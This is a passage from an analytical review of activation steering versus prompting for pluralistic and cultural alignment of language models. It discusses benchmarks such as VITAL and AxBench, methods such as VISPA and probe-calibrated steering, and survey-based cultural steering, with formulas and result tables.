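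$$\alpha = G^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.6\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}1.14\\-0.20\end{pmatrix},$$

a far gentler edit than 1.96 and −1.37. The overlap between the model's vectors is already close to the correlation between people, so little needs correcting. Pan and colleagues did not test such a default, and a correlation between survey scores need not translate into the same ratio of projections, let alone of emphasis in an answer.

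Such a default would suit typical people better than unusual ones. Pluralistic alignment is partly meant for people with unusual combinations of values, such as those who respect authority but feel little loyalty to any group. To serve them, a model has to be able to separate values that usually go together.

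## Steering systems compared with prompting on pluralism benchmarks

A developer could also serve someone with an unusual combination of values by describing that combination in the prompt. This takes a sentence or two and works on any model, so a steering system is only worth building if it does better or offers something a prompt can't. One steering system, VISPA, has been compared with prompting in detail, on a health benchmark called VITAL. VISPA's answers covered more perspectives than prompted answers, but on average VISPA was no better than a plain prompt at answering from a requested perspective.

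### How VITAL scores each form of pluralism

For *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) used a language model to filter existing collections of moral dilemmas, surveys and polls for items about health. This produced 13,601 situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions. Human annotators checked a tenth of the items and considered 80% of that sample health-related.

Each Overton pluralism item pairs a situation with about seven relevant values. For example, the values for "Abstain from vaccination" include health, autonomy and the duty to protect others. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one text implies another, checks each sentence of the answer for the listed values. The score, called coverage, is the percentage of those values that the answer expresses.

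Shetty and colleagues found that longer answers tend to score higher, since every sentence is another chance to match a value. For example, Llama 2 13B covered 14.8% of the values when its answers averaged 6.7 sentences, and 33.0% with a different method whose answers averaged 15.3 sentences.

For steerable pluralism, the score is the percentage of answers that fit a requested attribute. In most items, the model is given a situation and a value and has to say whether the value supports the situation, opposes it or could do either. For example, the duty to protect others presumably opposes abstaining from vaccination. A model that understands the value can get this right even if it can't write a whole answer from that point of view. The remaining items are survey questions that the model has to answer as a member of some demographic group would.

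Distributional pluralism uses the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's distribution of answers $P$ and the reference distribution $Q$:

$$d(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{R_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log\frac{Q_i}{R_i}},\qquad R=\frac{P+Q}{2}.$$

Suppose 70% of people choose option A and 30% choose B. A model that gives A a probability of 98% has a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.35 from the human distribution (with base-2 logarithms), while a model that gives each option 50% has a distance of 0.17. The second model scores better, although only the first identifies the majority view. Any method that makes an overconfident model less certain can therefore improve this score without adding information about what people think.

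### How VISPA produces an answer

*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two models. A small open-weight model, Llama 2 7B or Llama 3 8B, writes short comments on the question, and the system steers each comment toward a single value. A main model then reads the comments and gives the final answer. According to Zheng and colleagues, combining several directions in one generation would make the text unstable and dilute the values.

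VISPA draws on a pool of 31 values: Schwartz's ten basic values, six cultural dimensions such as individualism, seven moral theories including Ubuntu and Confucianism, four concepts from AI safety, and four that Western research tends to neglect (face, karma, honour and spirituality). An NLI model scores how relevant each value is to the question, and VISPA keeps the top six.

For the scenario "Destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies from dying of cancer", VISPA selected benevolence, justice, virtue ethics, harmfulness, utilitarianism and achievement. The benchmark listed protection of life, property rights, environmental protection and the rule of law. Benevolence and utilitarianism plausibly lead to the protection of life, but nothing on VISPA's list clearly covers the environment or property.

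A broad pool of values also does little for pluralism if the same few keep ranking highest. Harmfulness ranked first for 35% of the Overton situations and in the top six for 66%, though hardly anyone holds it as a value. Spirituality made the top six for 2.5%, face for 0.8% and Ubuntu for 0.7%. On the distributional questions, these last three were at or near zero.

Zheng and colleagues tried three edits to steer the comments. Each adds a direction to the activations at layers 10 to 25 and uses contrast pairs that describe the same scenario with opposite stances on the value.

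- *Projection-based steering* takes the first principal component of the paired differences and adds it at a fixed strength.
- *Averaging-based steering* adds the difference of means, with a fixed strength for each value.
- *Probe-calibrated steering*, the default, uses the weights $w$ of a linear probe as the direction and adjusts the strength to the input.

The default comes from ConVA, the 2025 method by Jin and colleagues that Yang and colleagues used as a baseline for their neuron edits. It looks for the smallest push that brings the probe's confidence up to a threshold $P_0$. A push of length $\epsilon$ along $w/\lVert w\rVert$ raises the probe's score $w\cdot h+b$ by $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert$, so

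$$\epsilon=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\log\frac{P_0}{1-P_0}-(w\cdot h+b)}{\lVert w\rVert}\right).$$

With $P_0=0.9$, $\lVert w\rVert=2$ and a score of −1, the push is (2.20 + 1)/2 = 1.6. With a score of 3, the probe already gives a probability of 95%, which exceeds $P_0$, so the method adds nothing. ConVA also has a gate that applies the vector only when the value it represents is relevant to the question. In VISPA, the selection step does this.

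The main model uses the comments differently for each form of pluralism. For an Overton answer, it summarises all six. For a steerable answer, it receives as a reference the comment that best matches the requested value. For a distributional answer, VISPA merges the answer distributions from the individual comments into one.

In VISPA, the main model reads comments generated with steering in its prompt but is not steered itself, so the method also works with a closed model such as ChatGPT. However, the comments take up prompt space, which steering usually avoids. Selecting the values takes about 7 seconds per question, and writing the comments takes another 37 to 46 seconds.

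### Coverage of several perspectives

Zheng and colleagues compared VISPA with two earlier systems that also collect comments. ModPlural (2024) gets them from several small models, each fine-tuned to represent a different community. Ethos, the system in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025), has one model write them as different personas. Zheng and colleagues took their VITAL baselines from earlier papers but left out the simplest competitor, a prompt that asks for pluralism, which Shetty and colleagues had already tested on the same models. The table includes results for that prompt, and all figures are percentages of values covered.

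| Main model | Plain question | Pluralism prompt | ModPlural | Ethos | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.4 | 23.1 | 35.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 14.8 | 22.3 | 35.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 30.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 22.2 | 30.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 22.3 | 44.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 25.1 | 42.7 | 37.9 |
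| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 32.2 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 34.9 |

VISPA beat the pluralism prompt on all seven models. Its average advantage was 5.0 points over the pluralism prompt and 9.5 points over the plain question. Ethos beat VISPA on the two Qwen models and nearly tied with it on a set of general, non-health questions, where Ethos scored 30.0% and VISPA scored 30.3% with Llama 2 13B as the main model.

Coverage fell sharply when Zheng and colleagues replaced the steering directions with random vectors, so the directions matter in some way. With Llama 3 8B as the main model, for example, it dropped from 30.7% to 12.3%, which is lower than with the plain question. The choice of values made little difference, though. Average coverage over six main models was 34.7% with six values picked at random, 36.7% with the six most relevant values, and 36.3% with Schwartz's ten values on every question. Most of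 the gain therefore seems to come from giving the main model several coherent comments to summarise.

The obvious control would be to prompt the small model for the same comments, for example with "comment on this from the standpoint of benevolence", without steering its activations. If those comments raised coverage just as much, steering would be unnecessary. Ethos is close to this control, and its lower average favours VISPA. But Ethos uses personas that differ from VISPA's values, so the gap could come from the choice of perspectives as well as from the steering.

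Two volunteers also compared answers to 100 situations and chose the one that better reflected pluralistic values. They preferred VISPA to the plain answer 84% of the time, to ModPlural 65% of the time, and to Ethos 55% of the time, with 30% ties. ModPlural was harder to beat than the plain answer, although its coverage was lower on six of the seven models, so human judgments and the NLI model's coverage scores evidently measure different things.

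### Answering from a requested perspective

VISPA had no overall advantage in the steerable results, which are the closest match to what most steering research aims for. With Llama 3 8B writing the comments, its average accuracy was 52.5%, compared with 53.7% for the plain prompt. VISPA scored higher in seven of the fourteen comparisons (seven main models, each compared separately on value items and survey items) and lower in the other seven.

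Steering did worst against plain prompting on models that could already do the task. Llama 3 8B got 67.7% of the value items right with a plain prompt but 52.6% when given a steered comment. It also did worse with comments from ModPlural (41.8%) and Ethos (50.3%), so the problem is probably not specific to steering. If a model can already work out that a duty to protect others opposes refusing a vaccine, a paragraph from another source may only distract it. Two newer main models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B, showed a similar pattern, with the plain prompt scoring higher in three of their four comparisons.

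Some of VISPA's gains may not come from steering either. Accuracy on the value items rose from 34% to about 50% for Llama 2 7B. But for both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, it stayed between 49.2% and 50.2% under all three edits and with either model writing the comments. This pattern would appear if the main model gave nearly the same answer to every item regardless of the comments.

The survey items also suit VISPA poorly. They require predicting a demographic group's answers, but the pool of values has no entry for a political party or an age group. A comment that favours tradition is at best indirect evidence of how older respondents answered.

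### Matching a population

VISPA looks strongest on the distributional questions. Its average Jensen-Shannon distance over the seven main models was 0.23, compared with 0.34 for the plain question, 0.27 for ModPlural and 0.26 for Ethos. Its lead over Ethos came mainly from the moral dilemmas. On the opinion polls, Ethos was closer to the human answers for four of the seven models.

VISPA kept more than half of its improvement when it used random values. On the six models in that test, the average distance fell from 0.34 with the plain question to 0.27 with random values and 0.23 with selected ones. Averaging probably explains a good part of the improvement with random values, because chat models usually put too much probability on one option and merging several answers spreads it out. Shetty and colleagues measured the same effect with ModPlural, which raised the entropy of Qwen2.5 7B's answers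 from 0.43 to 1.15. The further drop from 0.27 to 0.23 is better evidence that relevant values help, because both versions merge six comments.

### The cost in fluency

The three edits have different strengths. The table shows their average scores across the seven main models, with Llama 3 8B writing the comments. The last two columns describe the comments themselves.

| Edit | Coverage | Steerable accuracy | Distributional distance | Repetition | Gibberish |
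|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection-based | 43.1% | 49.6% | 0.28 | 0.3% | 6.8% |
| Averaging-based | 38.6% | 50.3% | 0.28 | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Probe-calibrated | 36.4% | 52.5% | 0.23 | 17.3% | 0.7% |

Probe calibration, which steers no harder than necessary, almost eliminated gibberish but produced the most repetition. Steering also raised perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model, from 13.98 to 16.05. Zheng and colleagues call this increase minimal, which seems fair for comments that another model will rewrite. The increase would matter more if users read the steered text directly.

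The default edit had the lowest coverage of the three. Averaging-based steering did slightly better, even though its comments were a third as long and one in eight was gibberish. The main model can apparently turn poor comments into an answer that mentions many values, so high coverage is weak evidence that the steering worked well.

### Steering from fifty annotated examples

A vector could still be useful if it let someone convey a perspective with very little data. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2025) tested this in *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback*. They took 50 examples with written feedback $c_a$ from an annotator $a$, ran the model on each example $x_i$ with and without the feedback in the prompt, and encoded both activations with a sparse autoencoder. The steering vector is the average difference:

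$$s_a=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathrm{enc}\big(h(x_i\mid c_a)\big)-\mathrm{enc}\big(h(x_i)\big)\Big).$$

On new inputs, they gave the model no feedback and instead added $s_a$ to the encoded activation. The vector is meant to preserve the feedback's effect on the model.

On GlobalOpinionQA, a set of international survey questions, steering reduced the Jensen-Shannon distance from human answers from 0.345 to 0.291 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.414 to 0.289 in Gemma 2 9B. Putting three random examples in Gemma's prompt gave almost the same distance, 0.290, but the steered model was much better at identifying the most popular answer, with an F1 score of 42% against 1%. The distance alone doesn't show this difference, so the case for steering looks stronger when the F1 score is included.

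Steering had mixed results on two legal tasks, although the abstract describes the gains as consistent. For detecting hate speech, prompting with three examples worked better than steering in both models, and steering lowered Gemma's F1 score for the positive class from 36.8% to 21.4%. For detecting misinformation with legal consequences, steering raised that score slightly in Llama and by about five points in Gemma.

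The vectors showed some sign of carrying the intended perspectives. The vector for the strictest legal definition of hate speech, advocating genocide, made the model reject the hate speech label most often. But most of the other vectors behaved alike, although their definitions came from sources as different as human rights law and social media policies.

Luo and colleagues also tested a version that kept written feedback in the prompt for every input and merged the predictions. On the survey questions, this version clearly outperformed steering, with distances of 0.245 and 0.239. A steering vector built from 50 examples is therefore a fallback for when nobody can supply feedback on each new input.

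### Prompting and steering on general concepts

VITAL covers one domain, and much of VISPA's final answer depends on the main model. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering and prompting more directly, though on general concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge and not on values. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The model had to work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), relevance to the instruction ($r$) and fluency ($f$), and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

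$$S=\frac{3}{\frac1c+\frac1r+\frac1f}.$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. A vector therefore scores zero if it puts the bridge in every sentence but the output doesn't follow the instruction. Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each concept on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. They also used AUC to measure how well most of the methods detect a concept in text.

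| Method | Detecting the concept | Steering toward it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting far outperformed every method that adds a vector. The gap was larger in the bigger model, where prompting's score rose from about 0.7 to 1.07 while the difference-of-means score stayed low. The probe's direction is the clearest example so far of one that detects a concept almost perfectly but barely steers the model toward it.

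Sparse autoencoders performed poorly partly because their features were badly labeled. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose features by how well their activity matched the tags Stack Exchange users had given their posts, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. Features chosen this way steered about as well as LoRA but less well than prompting. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

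The result that most changes the picture comes from Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*. They compared a model's activations on the same text with and without an instruction in the prompt, and found that the instruction changes some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. Instead of adding the same vector everywhere, their method lets the strength depend on the activation:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot h+b)\,z.$$

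Here $z$ is the steering direction, and $w$ and $b$ determine how strongly to apply it to each token. They trained all three, at every layer, to reproduce the activations that a prompt would have caused. At layer 20 of the two AxBench models, steering scored 0.871 in the small model and 1.120 in the larger one, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. The scores improved because the concept was more strongly present in the answers, but the small model's answers also became noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

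The varying strength accounts for only part of the improvement over a plain difference of means. Most of it comes from training and access to all layers, since a constant vector at every layer, trained with the same objective, already reached 0.783 and 1.053.

Prompting no longer beats all steering methods on AxBench. It still beats simple vectors in most studies of values, and Heyman and Vandeputte's new method needs dozens of training examples per concept. Their method is a trained, nonlinear edit, a kind that Xu and Sun did not try on ethical frameworks. It is unclear whether it would separate Kantian from utilitarian answers, because a prompt's activations may be much easier to imitate for a topic like a bridge than for a line of argument.

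### What a vector can do that a prompt can't

The most distinctive advantage of a vector is continuous strength. A prompt can ask for "slightly more" emphasis on fairness, while the number $\alpha$ can take any value. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, gave this idea a definition. A request consists of values $a_i$ with intensities $\lambda_i$, and a model is steerable if its answer $y$ to a question $x$ satisfies

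$$I(y\mid x,a_i)\approx\lambda_i\quad\text{for every } i,$$

where $I$ measures how strongly the answer expresses a value.

Measuring $I$ is difficult. When Kim and colleagues asked several language models to rate texts from −10 to 10, the models disagreed for 48% of the items even on whether the text supported or opposed the value. Asking which of two texts expresses the value more strongly was more reliable. They fitted a score $\theta$ to each text such that the probability of ranking text 1 above text 2 is

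$$\frac{e^{\theta_1}}{e^{\theta_1}+e^{\theta_2}},$$

and then placed new answers on this scale by comparing them with texts already on it. Disagreements about the sign fell to 29%, and agreement with human labels on which of two texts is stronger rose from 77% to 84%.

Kim and colleagues specified values and intensities in the prompt instead of editing activations. Across ten models, they found that the response to requested intensity was asymmetric, and that a strong value tended to dominate when a prompt combined several. Prompts are therefore imprecise controls. But being able to adjust $\alpha$ finely does not guarantee fine control over the answers, and none of the pluralism benchmarks above tests whether it does. VISPA's default edit does not let the user choose $\alpha$ at all, since it stops once the probe detects the value. Running Kim and colleagues' comparisons on answers at increasing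 $\alpha$ would show whether vectors give more precise control than prompts.

In AxBench, stronger steering always made answers less relevant to the instruction. The right strength differs between vectors, and Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* that finding it can take hundreds of sampled answers per vector. They avoid this search by training the strength together with the direction. Their vectors act on only a few prompt tokens and no generated tokens, and they outperformed vectors that act on the whole text.

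Steering vectors take up no prompt space, which could help a service that stores long descriptions of many perspectives. They can also supplement a prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte tested instructions about format, such as how many sections to write, and found that combining their single-layer edit with the prompt raised compliance from 72.5% to 89.8% in Phi-3 mini and from 85.7% to 93.1% in Gemma 2 9B. Coherence fell in some models. For a developer who already uses prompts, adding steering is probably more realistic than replacing the prompt with it.

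The ability to mix values is a weaker argument for steering than it appears. When Pan and colleagues tested equal mixtures, naming the values in the prompt worked better than steering, and VISPA does not mix vectors at all.

All these uses require access to the model's activations, which outside users of a closed model usually lack. These users can steer a small open model and pass its comments to the closed one, as VISPA does, but the closed model then processes the steered text like any other part of its prompt.

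## Steering toward cultures measured by surveys

International surveys provide numerical targets for steering a model with a vector of adjustable strength. Researchers can plot a country's average answers as a point on a two-axis map, place a model on the same map, and measure how much closer steering brings it to the country. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, tried this with three small models and four countries: Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. On average, combining a vector with a detailed prompt brought the models closest to the countries' survey coordinates. But steering along one axis also moved the models a long way along the other.

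### From survey answers to a point on the map

The Inglehart-Welzel map is based on ten questions from the World Values Survey. Five mainly determine where a country stands between traditional and secular-rational values: the importance of God, whether children should learn obedience or independence, abortion, national pride, and respect for authority. The other five mainly determine where it stands between survival and self-expression values: whether security matters more than self-expression, happiness, homosexuality, willingness to sign a petition, and trust in other people.

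Factor analysis, a method that looks for a few weighted sums behind many correlated answers, turns the ten averages into two coordinates. In a standard version, a country's position on axis $a$ is

$$x_a=\sum_{j=1}^{10} w_{aj}\,\frac{m_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j},$$

where $m_j$ is the country's average answer to question $j$, $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and spread of that answer in the reference data, and $w_{aj}$ is the weight of the question on the axis. A question usually has a large weight on one axis and a smaller one on the other.

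To place a model on the cultural map, a researcher needs ten numbers from it that are comparable with the survey data. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg et al., 2023) compared the answers of five GPT models with nationally representative survey data and found that all five resembled English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Prompting the three newest models to answer from a particular country's perspective brought their answers closer to the survey data for 71–81% of the countries and territories.

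### A question about religion becomes a question about holidays

Smaller models often answer survey questions badly or not at all. When Dang and colleagues asked the questions directly, Llama refused 10% of them under a short country prompt and 30% under a longer one, while 40% of Qwen's answers were 5 or 6 out of 10. So they rewrote the questions as dilemmas with two options. For example, they turned "How important is religion in your life?" into a company's proposal to replace religious holidays with elective ones, which the model has to support or oppose.

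They randomised which option was A and which was B, and read the model's raw scores for the two letters. If $z_{\text{pos}}$ belongs to the secular or self-expressive option and $z_{\text{neg}}$ to its opposite, the result is

$$P=\frac{e^{z_{\text{pos}}}}{e^{z_{\text{pos}}}+e^{z_{\text{neg}}}}.$$

Raw scores of 2 and 1 give $P = 0.73$, which becomes 7.6 on a scale from 1 to 10. Averages of these values replace a country's average answers.

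This conversion treats the model's certainty about a choice as strength of conviction. A person who rates the importance of God at 7 out of 10 has a moderately religious outlook, whereas a model with $P = 0.73$ may just be unsure which option to pick. The choice can also mean different things to different people. A devout Hindu whose employer closes for Christmas might support elective holidays to have Diwali off, but the scoring would count that answer as secular.

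Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the dilemmas in English, and the researchers selected 600 of them, divided equally among family, workplace and legal settings. They used half to build the vectors and half to test them. Two human annotators and a language model checked the test half, and at least two of the three accepted 296 of the 300 dilemmas as relevant, neutral and realistic.

### Do people answer the dilemmas as they answer the survey?

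Dang and colleagues also gave 65 Vietnamese respondents the ten original questions and 30 of the dilemmas, three for each question. For six of the ten questions, respondents' direct answers predicted their choices in the dilemmas, according to at least one of two statistical tests. The table gives the rank correlations, which should be positive if the dilemmas measure the same thing as the survey.

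| Question | Main axis | Correlation | Significant in either test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of God | Traditional–secular | 0.65 | Yes |
| Respect for authority | Traditional–secular | 0.58 | Yes |
| Obedience or independence | Traditional–secular | 0.41 | Yes |
| National pride | Traditional–secular | 0.12 | No |
| Abortion | Traditional–secular | 0.07 | Yes |
| Homosexuality | Survival–self-expression | 0.57 | Yes |
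| Happiness | Survival–self-expression | 0.20 | No |
| Signing a petition | Survival–self-expression | 0.13 | No |
| Security or self-expression | Survival–self-expression | −0.11 | No |
| Trust | Survival–self-expression | −0.30 | Yes |

Trust is one of the six, but its correlation is negative, meaning that respondents who said that most people can be trusted chose the trusting option less often. Homosexuality is therefore the only question on the survival–self-expression axis with a significant result in the expected direction. The traditional–secular axis did much better. Dang and colleagues attribute some of the failures to differences in content, since the happiness dilemmas set happiness against duty rather than measure how happy anyone is. That seems right, but it also means that a model's position on the survival–self-expression axis is a poor guide to how a person with the same position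 would answer the survey.

### Prompts, vectors and both together

The three models were Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B. To compute a vector for each axis, Dang and colleagues gave a model each dilemma followed by one option, then the same dilemma followed by the other, and averaged the differences in its activations. None of these texts named a country, so the vectors represent the poles of an axis and contain nothing specifically Danish or Vietnamese. The researchers added the vectors at four layers per model, all in the first half of the network or just past its middle.

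They tried two prompts. In the short one, they told the model it was a person born and living in the target country. In the detailed one, they gave it a local name and described the country's average answer to each survey question. They also combined the detailed prompt with either the original vector or one rebuilt with the prompt in place. The table shows the distance to the human coordinates, averaged over the four countries, with the original vector in the last column.

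| Model | Default | Short prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Gemma | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.5 |

The combination was best on average in all three models, and Dang and colleagues report that it also beat vectors alone. Only Qwen got very close to the human positions. The short prompt hardly helped. Tao and colleagues found otherwise, but their models were far larger and answered the survey questions themselves.

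Dang and colleagues found that the combinations improved significantly on the default model in 22 of 24 cases, the detailed prompt in 5 of 12 and the short prompt in 1 of 12. The significance tests do not compare the combinations with the detailed prompt alone, which is the comparison a developer would need. In Gemma, the detailed prompt alone came closer to Denmark (a distance of 1.19) than either combination did (1.63 and 2.09). The researchers chose the vector's strength for each model and country to minimise the distance to the target, using different scenarios from those in the final test. The prompts had no comparable setting to tune.

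The detailed prompts probably contain a mistake as well. They describe the Danish person as "Not very happy" and the Mexican as "Not at all happy", although both populations usually report high happiness in surveys. Someone may have read the labels from a reversed scale. The error could push a model in the wrong direction on the survival–self-expression axis, which includes a question about happiness.

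The direction of the vectors is also puzzling. By definition they point toward secular and self-expressive values, which the default models already favoured. Adding them should have moved the models further from India, Mexico and Vietnam, but with the detailed prompt it usually moved them closer. And when Dang and colleagues added the self-expression vector to Llama without a prompt, the model moved toward *survival* values in all three settings. Perhaps the sign of the vectors was reversed in the code or the text, which would not affect the distances.

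A more troubling explanation is that the edit weakened the models' preferences. A model that has no clear preference between the options, or that always picks A, has an average $P$ near 0.5 because the options appear in random order. It would score in the middle of every scale and look less Western without expressing any other country's values. Negative steering strengths moved the models in the opposite direction, which is evidence against this explanation. Steering with random vectors of the same length would be a better test.

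Steering also made the models worse at general knowledge questions. On 1,000 questions from Global-MMLU, a multilingual exam, combining the detailed prompt with the original vector lowered accuracy from 58.5% to 57.5% in Llama, from 73.4% to 70.0% in Qwen, and from 60.8% to 53.6% in Gemma. The prompt alone accounted for 4.6 of the 7.2 points that Gemma lost. Dang and colleagues call the overall drop moderate, which is fair for Llama and Qwen, but a developer would have reason to worry about Gemma.

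### How far the other axis moved

To measure spillover, Dang and colleagues divided the movement along the unintended axis by the movement along the intended one:

$$E=\frac{|\Delta d_{\text{unintended}}|}{|\Delta d_{\text{intended}}|}.$$

They call this the entanglement ratio. It is 0 if steering toward self-expression doesn't change the traditional–secular coordinate, and 1 if it changes both coordinates equally.

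| Model and method | All | Family | Legal | Workplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, vector | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Llama, combination | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Gemma, vector | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Gemma, combination | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Qwen, vector | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Qwen, combination | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

With vectors alone, the unintended axis therefore moved 0.72 to 0.81 times as far as the intended one. Adding the detailed prompt helped noticeably only in Llama. Workplace dilemmas had the highest ratios in every case except Qwen with vectors alone, where they had the lowest.

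The setting also affected how far the models moved and in which direction. At a strength of 0.2, the self-expression vector moved Qwen 0.15 units toward self-expression in workplace dilemmas and 0.22 units toward survival in legal ones, and the overall change was almost zero. The combination tended to overshoot in legal dilemmas, where Qwen went 10% to 16% past the target for Vietnam on both axes and for Mexico on the survival–self-expression axis. For Denmark, Gemma moved away from the target on that axis in every setting. So an average over settings can hide errors that would matter to someone asking about a court case or a dispute at work.

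Dang and colleagues point out that the two axes also correlate across countries, at $r = 0.474$, so the coupling in the models may reflect a real dependency between values. Such a dependency would account for some of the spillover. If both axes have the same spread, a correlation of 0.474 means that a country one unit further toward self-expression is on average 0.47 units more secular. The vectors moved the second axis about one and a half times that far. The ratio is also unsigned, so it would be just as high if a push toward self-expression made a model more traditional, the opposite of the pattern across countries.

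The average relationship between the two axes is the wrong standard for steering toward a particular country. A correlation of 0.474 leaves 78% of the variation on one axis unexplained by the other, and some countries lie far from the trend. Russia, for example, combines fairly secular values with survival values on the published map. A model that starts out secular and self-expressive has to change on one axis and hardly at all on the other to reach Russia's position. A vector that always moves both would miss it, even if its spillover matched the worldwide trend. The problem is worse for individuals, because a country average is already a coarse target and a correlation between country averages need not hold among the people of any one country.

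Some of the measured coupling between the axes may come from the survey questions. Abortion belongs mainly to one axis and homosexuality to the other, but people who are permissive about one tend to be permissive about the other, and a model trained on their writing has probably learned this correlation. Reporting the change in answers to each of the ten questions would show whether a vector shifts a whole outlook or mostly sexual ethics. The Gram-matrix correction of Pan and colleagues would also be worth applying to the two vectors, though separating them cleanly inside the model would not guarantee that their effects on the map are separate.

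### When a model uses what it knows about a country

Steering can only bring out what a model has learned, so it matters whether a model gives a Western-sounding answer because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it did not use it. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, found many cases of unused knowledge. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered orange, but when asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green.

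One study tested seven models in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali on questions about likely names, cities and local customs. In most models, English questions that named the country got over 10 percentage points more localised answers than questions in the local language that did not name it. For one multilingual model in Bengali, the gap was 68 points. The gap was smaller in larger models, falling from 37 points in Llama 3.1 8B to 20 in the 70B version. Including a single local word in the prompt, such as a dish or a currency, closed most of the gap.

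Veselovsky and colleagues copied the activation at the last token from one prompt into another to find the layers at which the country affects the answer. The first prompt contained a cultural cue and labelled its options A and B. The second had no such cue and labelled them 1 and 2. If the copied activation already encoded the chosen letter, the model should produce a letter, and if it encoded only the culture, the model should produce the number of the local option. In Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, copying at early layers changed little and copying at late layers mostly produced letters. Copying between about layers 23 and 30 made the number of the local option more likely. The cultural cue therefore seems to reach the last token in a form that the model can still apply to differently labelled options.

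They then built steering vectors by subtracting activations without a country from activations with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". On the questions about cities, a vector from English prompts raised the share of localised answers from 43% to 69%, while stating the country in the prompt raised it to 100%. On CulturalBench, an existing set of questions about cultural knowledge, the share was 75% without steering, 78% with the vector and 86% with the country stated. Vectors from questions about names worked about as well on the other tasks as vectors from all the tasks together. Steering gave a similar improvement in a follow-up with options from several countries. The original questions always included an American option, so a vector could have succeeded on them by pushing the model away from the United States.

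Prompting was better at getting the right answer. In stories, however, steering preserved more variety than naming the country did, and a language model rated the steered stories less stereotypical and more faithful to the culture, though no readers from the five cultures rated them. These tests also concern knowledge about a culture, whereas Dang and colleagues were interested in its values. A model can produce common Turkish names and still respond to a dispute between a father and his daughter as an American would.

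Yu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *CulTrace*, followed the process through the layers. They trained a decoder for each layer to answer questions in words about the model's activations. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked to name a snack commonly eaten in South Korean shopping malls, the decoded text first concerned snacks in general, then Japanese snacks around layers 10 to 14, and Korean snacks from layer 18. On one set of questions, the correct country first appeared at layer 12.8 on average for China and 13.2 for the United States, but at 21.9 for Algeria. Before that, the decoded text often mentioned a larger region, such as North Africa, or a default country, which was Japan for Llama and the United States for Gemma 3 4B.

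Some of this may come from the decoders, since a decoder produces text even when the activation is unclear, and "Japan" may be its default answer. Yu and colleagues showed that the decoded explanations resembled the model's later explanations more when the activations came from cultural questions than from science questions. So the decoders do use the activations, but they could still be biased when the activations contain little information. An earlier version of the paper, *Entangled in Representations* (2025), used another method and concluded that less documented cultures were *less* susceptible to cultural bias, probably because the model contained little information about them. The rewritten version finds more confusion for such cultures, so the result seems to depend on the method.

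The loss may also happen later. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of mythological knowledge in 18 open models, attributes the failures it examined to suppression when the model produces its output. One model could have both problems, and they would need different remedies. Adding a vector at the middle layers might help a model settle on Algeria sooner but do little if later layers suppress the answer.

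### Neurons and sparse features for culture

A different way to locate culture is to look for individual neurons. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, ran four models on texts from six cultures, each paired with one language, and recorded how often each neuron was active. They divided a neuron's activation rate for each culture by the sum of its rates, giving shares $q_m$, and computed the entropy

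$$H=-\sum_m q_m\log q_m.$$

A neuron that responds equally to all six cultures has an entropy of 1.79. One that is active on half of the Persian tokens but only 2% of the others has an entropy of 0.72. The researchers classified the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy as culture-specific, and used the same method on Wikipedia text to find language-specific neurons.

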